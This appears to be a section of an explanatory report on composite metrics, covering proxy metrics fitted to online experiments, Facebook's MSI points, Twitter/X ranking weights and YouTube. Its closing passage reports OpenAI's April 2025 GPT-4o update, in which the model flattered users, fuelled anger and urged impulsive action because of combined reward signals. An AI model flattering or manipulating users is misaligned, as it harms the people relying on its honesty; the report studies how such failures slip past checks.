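Jackson warns against using the index to reward or punish teachers because they could inflate grades or stop reporting absences and bad behaviour. He suggests basing rewards on measures that are harder to manipulate, such as classroom observations and surveys of pupils and parents, or pupils' behaviour the following year, when their former teacher no longer records it.

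## Collections of online experiments: fitting a composite to past decisions

Bernard and colleagues had nine trials for testing the surrogate index, but a large online platform starts more experiments than that on a typical day. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, puts the number at 10,000 to 100,000 or more a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users. Most of these are A/B tests, in which the company randomly shows some users a changed version of the product and the rest the existing one. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. The company usually cares about a longer-term outcome, called its north star metric, such as how many people still use the product in six months.

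Each finished test estimates one change's effect on every metric the company records. With hundreds of tests, an analyst can check whether the changes that raised a composite also raised the north star. This is the trial-level association, which cancer researchers have to estimate from ten or twenty trials. The association across people is a poor substitute here too. Sigerson and colleagues point out that users who click more this week are more likely to stay partly because they have more free time.

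### Proxy quality

Most product changes have tiny effects, so a useful proxy has to do two things. Its true effects must follow those of the north star, and they must be large enough to show through the random noise in an experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine both requirements into one number. They define proxy quality as the correlation between the *estimated* effect on the proxy and the *true* effect on the north star:

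proxy quality = (correlation of true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

The noise variance is how much the estimate would vary if the company repeated the same experiment with a new random assignment. Noise spreads out the estimates but is unrelated to the north star's true effect, so it appears only in the denominator. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users in the experiment.

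Suppose metric A's true effects correlate with the north star's at 0.9, but its noise variance is 8 times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. Metric B correlates at only 0.6 but has a noise ratio of 0.44, so its quality is 0.6/√(1 + 0.44) = 0.50. With a hundred times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.08 and 0.0044, and quality rises to 0.87 for A and 0.60 for B. The two metrics are equally good at about 5.6 times the original number of users. The best proxy for a given north star therefore depends on the size of the experiments.

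### Weights as an investment portfolio

The same formula applies to a composite. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose nonnegative weights, summing to one, that maximise

(weighted sum of the components' covariances with the north star) / (standard deviation of the composite's estimated effect)

Investors solve the same problem when they look for the portfolio with the highest return for its risk. Here the return is how closely a metric's true effects follow the north star's, and the risk includes the noise. The method doesn't give large weights to two metrics that move together, just as an investor avoids holding too many shares that rise and fall together. This limits the double counting that auditors find in published indices.

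The table applies the method to metrics A and B, assuming that the true effects on them have the same variance and correlate at 0.54, and that their noise is independent. The "right sign" columns give the chance that the estimated effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true effect on the north star, if effects are normally distributed around zero.

| | Quality, original size | Right sign | Quality, 100 times larger | Right sign |
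|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A alone | 0.30 | 60% | 0.87 | 83% |
| Metric B alone | 0.50 | 67% | 0.60 | 70% |
| Equal weights | 0.44 | 65% | 0.84 | 82% |
| Best weights | 0.55 | 69% | 0.88 | 84% |

The best weight on metric A is 17% in the smaller experiment and 78% in the larger one. In both, the best composite is only slightly better than the better metric alone, and an equally weighted composite is worse than that metric. Dawes's defence of equal weights assumed standardised components, and standardising the estimated effects first raises the equal-weight score in the smaller experiment to 0.53. In the larger experiment, the equal-weight score is still 0.84, below that of metric A alone.

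Because noise depends mainly on sample size, the company can set the weights before an experiment starts, which prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the result. However, weights that change with sample size make the composite harder to audit. The same gain in clicks may justify a launch in a small experiment but not in a large one, so a company that publishes its trade-offs has to publish them for several sample sizes.

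*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) extends this reasoning to cases where the company can measure the north star during the experiment, but only imprecisely. The north star then becomes one of the components. Chou used 15 Netflix tests with a total of 50 changed versions, taking "plays" as the north star and "clicks" as the proxy. About 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per version, the best blend relied entirely on clicks. At 5 million, the median size, clicks had 52% of the weight, and at 25 million only about 10%.

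His simulations also show that in larger experiments a rule based on the proxy alone more often approves changes that have no true effect on the north star, unless the two metrics' true effects correlate perfectly. This is because a larger experiment can detect smaller real effects on the proxy, even when the change doesn't affect the north star.

### Noise that looks like validity

To calculate proxy quality, an analyst needs the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the north star, but past experiments provide only estimates of these effects. Correlating the estimates usually makes the proxy look too good, because both come from the same users. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the group that sees the change, that group will click more and stay longer, even if the change does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly reshuffling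 which users in past experiments count as treated. No true effects remain after the reshuffling, but metrics that are correlated across users will still appear to have related effects.

Across many experiments,

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Tripuraneni and colleagues give an artificial example in which the true effects on a proxy and on the long-term outcome correlate at 0.2, the noise correlates at 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The estimated effects then correlate at (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 0.53. The numbers are exaggerated for illustration, but in their data the noise in many of the proxies correlated with the noise in the long-term outcome at about 0.6.

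Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that adding experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias, because the noise term depends on the number of users in each experiment.

Tripuraneni and colleagues remove the noise with a two-level hierarchical model. At the upper level, they assume that every experiment's true effects come from the same joint normal distribution. At the lower level, each estimate equals the true effect plus noise, and the analyst can calculate the covariance of the noise from the experiment's own users. Fitting the model finds the distribution of true effects that, with the known noise added, best accounts for the estimates. Larger experiments get more weight because their estimates are more precise.

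A simpler remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves. The analyst estimates the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the north star from the other. Both halves saw the same change, so the true effects are the same in each, but the noise in the two estimates is independent. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this idea to estimate long-term effects from many weak experiments.

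### Results on 307 experiments

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their composite on 307 experiments from an industrial recommendation system. Domain experts had picked three metrics they thought relevant to users' long-term satisfaction. The researchers fitted the weights on three-quarters of the experiments, tested them on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every experiment had been used for testing. The baseline composite used the same three metrics with fixed weights.

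| | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New composite | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Baseline composite | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric showed a statistically significant effect. The proxy score covers only experiments in which the north star showed a significant effect. It is the share of those experiments in which the proxy was also significant in the same direction, minus the share in which it was significant in the opposite direction.

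Both composites combine the strengths of the single metrics. Metric 1 agrees well with the north star but seldom shows an effect, while metric 2 often shows an effect but agrees poorly with the north star. Adapting the weights to each experiment's size adds a smaller advantage. The new composite's lead in proxy quality is unsurprising, since its weights maximise that measure. Its lead in proxy score is better evidence, because that is the measure the baseline's weights were chosen to maximise. But the researchers give no margin of error for either lead. They also acknowledge that the proxy score compares the proxy with a noisy estimate of the north star, and that the proxy shares some of that noise.

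A quality of 0.302 is also low. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the composite's estimate has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 58% for metric 2 alone. Many of the errors will involve changes with almost no effect and so do little harm, which means a company may still gain a lot over hundreds of decisions. Metric 3 shows that expert judgment can be unreliable, since it seemed a reasonable choice to people who knew the product but turned out to have almost no value as a proxy.

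### Sensitivity against agreement

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, worked with a similar system at Google, where the north star was the number of daily active users. They compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments, each lasting 30 days, and took the average of the last seven days as the long-term result. The more sensitive a metric was, the less its effects tended to correlate with the long-term north star. The early value of the north star had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity of all the metrics.

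Zito and colleagues keep these two properties separate rather than merging them into one formula. They look for every composite that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other set of weights gives more of one property without giving less of the other. Their most effective method on larger sets of metrics divides sensitivity into narrow bands and finds the weights with the highest correlation in each. The team then picks one of the resulting composites using its knowledge of the product. This keeps the value judgment visible, though a team could also pick the composite that favours its own work.

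They then used the chosen composite on more than 500 later experiments over six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early north star. When the long-term north star showed a significant effect, the composite detected it 72% of the time and the early north star 41%. In these experiments, the composite never showed a significant effect in the opposite direction to the long-term north star, though it did in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

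Testing the composite on later experiments is a strength, but these findings cover a minority of its significant results. The published figures imply that more than three-quarters of those results came from experiments in which the long-term north star showed no significant effect. For these experiments, Zito and colleagues report that the north star was higher on average when the composite was positive. Shared noise would produce some of this pattern even if the tested changes had no effect, because the same users supplied both measurements. Measuring the composite in one group of users and the north star in another would show how much of the pattern is real.

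### Two weeks of data against two months

Netflix tested the surrogate index on 200 of its own tests of personalisation algorithms, which included a total of 1,098 changed versions (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*). The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The index predicted this average from the same measure on each of the first 14 days, so its components were early readings of one outcome rather than different outcomes.

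Zhang and colleagues sorted each result into significantly positive, significantly negative or neutral, and report that the index and the 63-day result agreed about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were neutral, so labelling every version neutral would already have given 79% agreement. The 95% figure also seems slightly too high. About 86.5% of versions were neutral on the index, 7.5 points more than on the 63-day result, so the two can have agreed on at most 92.5% of versions.

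Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% were significantly positive after 63 days, and none turned out significantly negative. But it would have launched only 65% of all the versions that were significantly positive by then. Its main fault was therefore missing successful versions, and Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for this. A company that catches 65% of its successes needs about 54% more experiments to launch the same number of them, while cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many experiments. This assumes that extra experiments cost little and that the company has enough good ideas to test.

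The test was also easier than it would be for a truly distant outcome. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both come from the same users, so some agreement between them is automatic. The job-training study by Athey and colleagues had the same kind of overlap.

The Netflix result raises the question of whether a company needs a composite at all. The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that the early value of the north star metric is often hard to beat as a proxy, and many distrusted elaborate indices because nobody could explain why they had moved. They mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is an easier test than predicting the size of an effect. They also listed cases where the simple approach fails, such as travel bookings, which are too rare to count in a short test, and changes that raise revenue now but may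 drive customers away later. In Google's experience, an early north star can also agree well with the later one and still be too noisy to detect most of the changes that matter. A composite is worth its complexity mainly in these cases.

### Scoring a composite by what it would have launched

Agreement between metrics is only an indirect measure of what a company wants. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, propose estimating how much the north star would have gained in total if the company had used a given rule to decide all its past experiments. Calculating this directly overstates the gain, because each test's winner is chosen partly by luck. In their simulations, the direct calculation also made a bad proxy with strongly correlated noise look better than a good one when the experiments were not very large.

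One way to evaluate a proxy is to choose each test's winner using some of the users and measure that winner's effect on the north star using the others. A study of 123 Netflix tests used this method to compare the existing proxy with a new composite, a weighted sum fitted to past experiments. Netflix adopted a rule that used the composite and was estimated to raise the total gain by 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard. The rule accepted a significant result on either the existing proxy or the composite, so the gain doesn't come from the composite alone.

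A study from the online retailer Zalando confirms how much this separation of users matters. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) compared 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments. The benefit of his standard method for picking a proxy appeared to be 0.562 when he chose changes and measured their benefit on the same customers, but it was 0.249 when he used different customers for the two steps.

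But Provenzano also found that removing shared noise can make it harder to *rank* proxies correctly. In his example, proxy A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the north star's, and proxy B's have 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, because A is more closely related to the north star across customers, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting exactly this noise restores 1.0 and 0.8, but the gap between the proxies shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. Ranking them as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

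In simulations based on Zalando's data, the method that made no correction for shared noise ranked pairs of proxies correctly 82% of the time, while the most aggressive correction did so only 64% of the time. A milder correction, which adjusted only for each proxy's own noise, reached 85%. Only about a tenth of the variation in the measured effects on Zalando's north star was real, and this much noise makes any correction less worthwhile.

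The advantage of keeping the noise depends on whether metrics that are correlated across customers also tend to respond together to changes. They did at Zalando, but would not at a company that tests a lot of clickbait. Even where keeping the noise helps an analyst choose a proxy, the company has to remove it before claiming how well the chosen proxy works.

### Holdbacks

Zito and colleagues most strongly recommend a *cumulative holdback*, a check that does not use the old experiments. The company randomly selects a small group of users and withholds from them every change it launches based on the composite. After some months, it compares the north star between this group and everyone else, who received the changes as usual.

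A holdback can detect effects that no single experiment could. Suppose the comparison between the two groups has a standard error of 0.2%, and each launch raises the north star by 0.05%. The effect of one launch is too small to detect, but forty launches add up to 2%, or ten standard errors. If the company had used the composite to approve forty changes that did nothing, the two groups would be about equal, however good each change had looked in its own test. If the company assigns users to the holdback independently of the earlier tests, the noise that helped a change win doesn't carry over, so the holdback also avoids the problem of lucky winners.

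Zito and colleagues report that holdbacks caught some launches with small negative effects. But holdbacks deny some users improvements and require engineers to keep an old version running. Sigerson and colleagues note that the treatment keeps changing as the company adds to it, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one launch or to detect changes that interfere with each other. A holdback also shows only whether the approved changes worked, so a composite can pass the test even if using it leads the company to reject good ideas.

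### When the past is a poor guide

A composite fitted to past experiments is useful only if new experiments resemble them. The team at Google refits its composite every five to six months in case the typical effects of the changes it tests have shifted. Refitting can't help with the first experiment of a new kind. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index fitted to tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of a ranking algorithm.

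A composite can stop predicting the long-term goal once teams start optimizing it. One workshop participant described a company that finds a correlation between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending every user a notification every seven days, which would do little for day-60 activity. This is an example of causal Goodhart, and past experiments would not reveal the problem if no earlier team had tried the same tactic.

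The record of past experiments is also selective. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its first results are very good or very bad, and they reserve long holdbacks for their most important launches. If they use the composite to decide which experiments to continue, changes that score badly on it seldom get a long-term result. Analysts then have to assume that the composite is as reliable for identifying harmful changes as it is for identifying beneficial ones. They could check this if teams kept a random sample of experiments running regardless of early results.

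The experts thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but said that systematic public evidence is scarce. The known exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items. After two years, it was less active than other users. If Facebook had judged the change by a composite validated against two-month results, it could easily have approved it.

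Finally, the north star is itself a proxy. Sigerson and colleagues describe what platforms prioritise as long-term *business* outcomes. Daily active users, for example, counts someone who opens an app out of compulsion the same as someone who finds it valuable. A composite that favoured changes which increased compulsive use would score well on all the tests described here, including the holdback. A more sensitive composite could make matters worse, because the company could find and launch such changes faster. To detect this, the company would need a held-out outcome that does not measure use, such as whether people inside and outside the holdback say, some months later, that they are glad of the time they spent.

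## Deployed systems: composite objectives in use

Facebook tested one of its composites against users' well-being rather than their usage. In January 2018 the company began changing its News Feed ranking to give priority to posts that start conversations and meaningful interactions (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Facebook withheld the change from one group for six months and surveyed 100,000 people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company found no difference in general well-being. If half of those surveyed were in each group, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any gain for the average user was probably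 tiny.

### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook called its composite "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal company documents, lists its point values.

| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
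| Significant comment, message, reshare or event reply | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends. According to internal documents, the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and to staff fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook. To help set the weights, the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers more than it supports counting a comment as 30 likes.

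Before the multipliers, a post with 400 likes earned 400 points, while one with 40 likes and 20 long comments earned 640, whether the comments congratulated the author or attacked her. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this effect. A BuzzFeed list that mocked white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race, while the company's posts on self-care and animals were not spreading well.

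The new ranking did well by Facebook's business measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

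The company's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These reports come from people with a stake in the outcome. Peretti's business depended on Facebook, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise is measured from the autumn of 2017, before the change, when clashes over Catalan independence would have made debate angrier anyway.

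Facebook's comparison with a holdout group could not have settled the question either, because it measures how the ranking affects readers, given what publishers produce, and misses any effect on what publishers produce. If a party starts posting attacks because the formula rewards them, people in the holdout group see those attacks too.

### Removing parts of the formula

The best evidence that the composite did harm comes from tests in which Facebook reduced one part of it. That part, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing it for posts about politics and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

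A leaked internal Facebook post proposed extending the change for political posts to all subjects, because the software that recognised political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence or unrest. Hagey and Horwitz report that when staff presented Zuckerberg with a broader change, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore using MSI, the composite measure, to judge a correction to that same measure. If angry arguments raise the score, a change that removes them will appear harmful because the score will fall. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

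The weight on emoji reactions received more public attention. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, Washington Post) reported that Facebook had counted every reaction, including "angry", as five likes since 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) says the company's reasoning was that a reaction meant a post had made a greater emotional impression. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, Facebook's data scientists later confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* says that the company dropped a proposal to cut the weight in 2019 and reduced it to 1.5 likes in 2020. Facebook later gave "angry" a weight of zero.

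A Cato Institute commentary objects that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts spread. This is probably true across all posts, and it fits the report in *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* that setting the weight of "angry" to zero did not affect engagement. But a component with little influence overall can still decide the rank of posts where it is concentrated. A political post with 100 likes and 300 angry reactions earned 1,600 points, more than a family photo with 1,000 likes. Changing the emoji weights also left the larger incentive in place, since an angry comment could earn 30 points.

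Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Another spokesman, quoted by Canal Meio, said the company had tested several versions before launch and continually updated the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. That description is reasonable, but the team's proposals still had to avoid reducing MSI.

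### Twitter's published weights

Twitter, now called X, published the weights of its engagement formula in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls it the first time a major social media platform had done so. For each tweet, models predict the probability that the user will take various actions. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, which makes it an index model. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights, including these:

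| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |

The following example compares two tweets, using invented probabilities. The first is a holiday photo. A user has a 10% chance of liking it, a 0.3% chance of replying, and a 0.02% chance of replying and getting a response from the author. Its score on these three actions is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.015, or about 0.11. The second is a provocative opinion, with probabilities of 2%, 2% and 0.3% for the same actions. Its score is 0.01 + 0.27 + 0.225, or about 0.51. The opinion scores nearly five times as high, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The formula gives friendly and hostile replies the same weight.

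Signs that a user doesn't want a tweet, such as clicking "not interested", also had a large weight, which Narayanan welcomes because it lets people improve their feeds. But he warns that the published weights do not show how far a tweet will spread. The algorithm multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but their reach could have increased by more or less than that. An auditor also needs the predicted probabilities to find each component's effective weight, but Twitter could not release the trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy.

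Platforms often want to find the weights that keep the most users in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that no agreed method exists. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can try only a few sets of weights. Estimates from ordinary use are more precise but biased, because people who reply a lot differ in other ways from those who don't.

### What the ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023, shortly before the company published the ranking weights. They recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, outside their original timelines.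 The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

The table shows the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whether the reader wants to see more tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents (−0.17). The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets instead.

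Participants rated both sets, so differences between people do not explain these gaps. Milli and colleagues randomised the order of the tweets but did not assign people to different timelines for weeks, so the audit measures what the algorithm selected and how people reacted at the time. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation after up to three months. The audit's sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

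Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the latest tweets. Its composite therefore succeeded on the company's measure, but it picked political tweets that people said they wanted less. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a later study with a similar result. Posts from the accounts people followed reflected the values they said they held, but the content that the algorithm tended to amplify ran against those values.

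### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like it (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent, −1 for no) and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness, than the engagement ranking.

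The reduction came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, because readers didn't mind it. The drawback is that ranking by stated preference could show people more of what they already believe.

This part of the study was exploratory and limited by its small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant, itself a composite, that ranked tweets by stated preference and broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Ties are common with only three possible scores for twenty tweets, so hostility still has plenty of influence on the ranking.

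Few people answer surveys, so a platform that wants to do this for everyone has to predict preferences. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, where five of the seven platforms represented said they already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" They train a model on the answers and add its predictions to the ranking formula. Platforms usually show such surveys to a random sample of people, so heavy users can't dominate the results as they do with likes and comments.

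The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. The models also use engagement as an input. If a model predicts that a post is worth someone's time mainly because people comment on similar posts, the new component counts engagement a second time.

The wording of the question also matters, because people may like a post without thinking it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose a "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the answers' agreement with those measures is not independent evidence that either is right.

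Short tests of survey signals have given promising results. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another Facebook model, which used clicks on the small cross that hides a post, raised people's "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with how many users they kept in the long run, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

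### X's code in 2026

X did not keep its 2023 code up to date and released a new version in January 2026, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Documentation that X (2026) released in May describes a weighted sum of fifteen predicted actions. It gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Four of the actions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, lower the score. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that its model learns relevance from what people do. But someone still has to make a value judgment about how much weight a reply gets relative to a block.

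The list includes pausing on a post while scrolling. Narayanan had been pleased that the 2023 formula seemed to leave this out, because people also pause on trashy content that they would never share. (Milli and colleagues do list lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the predictions that Twitter used in April 2023.)

On 13 August 2026, X published working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. If the formula still multiplies weights by predicted probabilities, as it did in May, copying the link to one's own post doesn't simply add the weight of 40 likes, though people could try to influence what the model learns.

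The August release makes outside audits more feasible. *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that researchers with early access trained and ran the scoring model themselves. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people from evading them. An auditor can therefore examine the trade-offs between kinds of engagement but not everything that determines a post's reach. The code also can't replace an experiment like the one by Milli and colleagues, because it doesn't record whether people were glad to see the posts it selected.

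### Composites that improved long-run results

YouTube is the clearest case of a deployed composite that did better than a simpler target. Until 2012 it ranked videos to maximise clicks, but a misleading title can win a click for a video that people close after a few seconds. The company switched to a combination of clicks and watch time so that the target also reflected what people did after clicking. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run.

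The claim comes from YouTube, which has not published the weights or the size of the gain. A before-and-after comparison would also be weak evidence, because the site was growing quickly at the time. Even if the improvement was real, it shows only that the combination beat clicks alone, and watch time alone might have done as well.

In a second change, YouTube began to rank trashy and tabloid-like videos lower. People watched 0.5% less in the first three weeks, but by the third month they were watching more than a comparison group without the change. Because the extra component worked against the rest of the formula in the short run, a typical test of one or two weeks could have led YouTube to reject it. Facebook's quality rules also brought benefits only in the long run. The largest effects came from the rules against clickbait and against sites built mainly to show advertisements.

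These quality scores differ from the extra points in Facebook's MSI. Likes, comments and reshares all rise when a post provokes people, but a clickbait score depends on the post's content, so it can correct an error that the engagement measures share. The gains were still in watch time and activity, which measure use and don't show whether people were better off.

### Comparisons with simpler rules

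Facebook's experience shows that a composite can fail in ways its makers did not foresee, but not that a simpler target would have done better. The ranking before 2018 already combined reactions, comments and shares, so the holdout test compared two composites. Reducing the downstream component decreased false content, which is an argument against that component rather than against composites in general.

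Platforms have tested simply showing the latest posts first. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, this cut the time people spent by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. It also increased the share of posts people saw that came from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group likewise saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts, although Milli and colleagues found that the latest tweets were less angry than those the algorithm chose. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the platforms' normal rankings include quality measures as well as engagement, so switching to chronological order removed both. None of these experiments compared the full formula with a ranking by a single good measure, such as predicted answers to a survey.

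### The GPT-4o update

In AI training, a composite determines how the system itself behaves, not just which existing posts people see. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

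OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated responses become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI did not publish how the signals are weighted. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

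An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 6, while two new signals each give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the company adds either new signal alone, with a weight of 0.2 and 0.8 for the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it adds both, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, a reversal that testing each addition separately would miss.

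Several checks failed to stop the release:

- **Offline evaluations**, which test the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the users who tried the update liked it. These tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they shared a measure with the new reward signal. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, both will favour it.
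- **Expert testers** came closest. Some said that the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and OpenAI decided to launch because the users' response was positive.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. These measures address the right fault, since they add outcomes that don't depend on user approval. But a sycophancy test covers a failure the company already knows about. The next failure may be different, which is a reason to give weight to testers who can report problems they weren't asked to look for.

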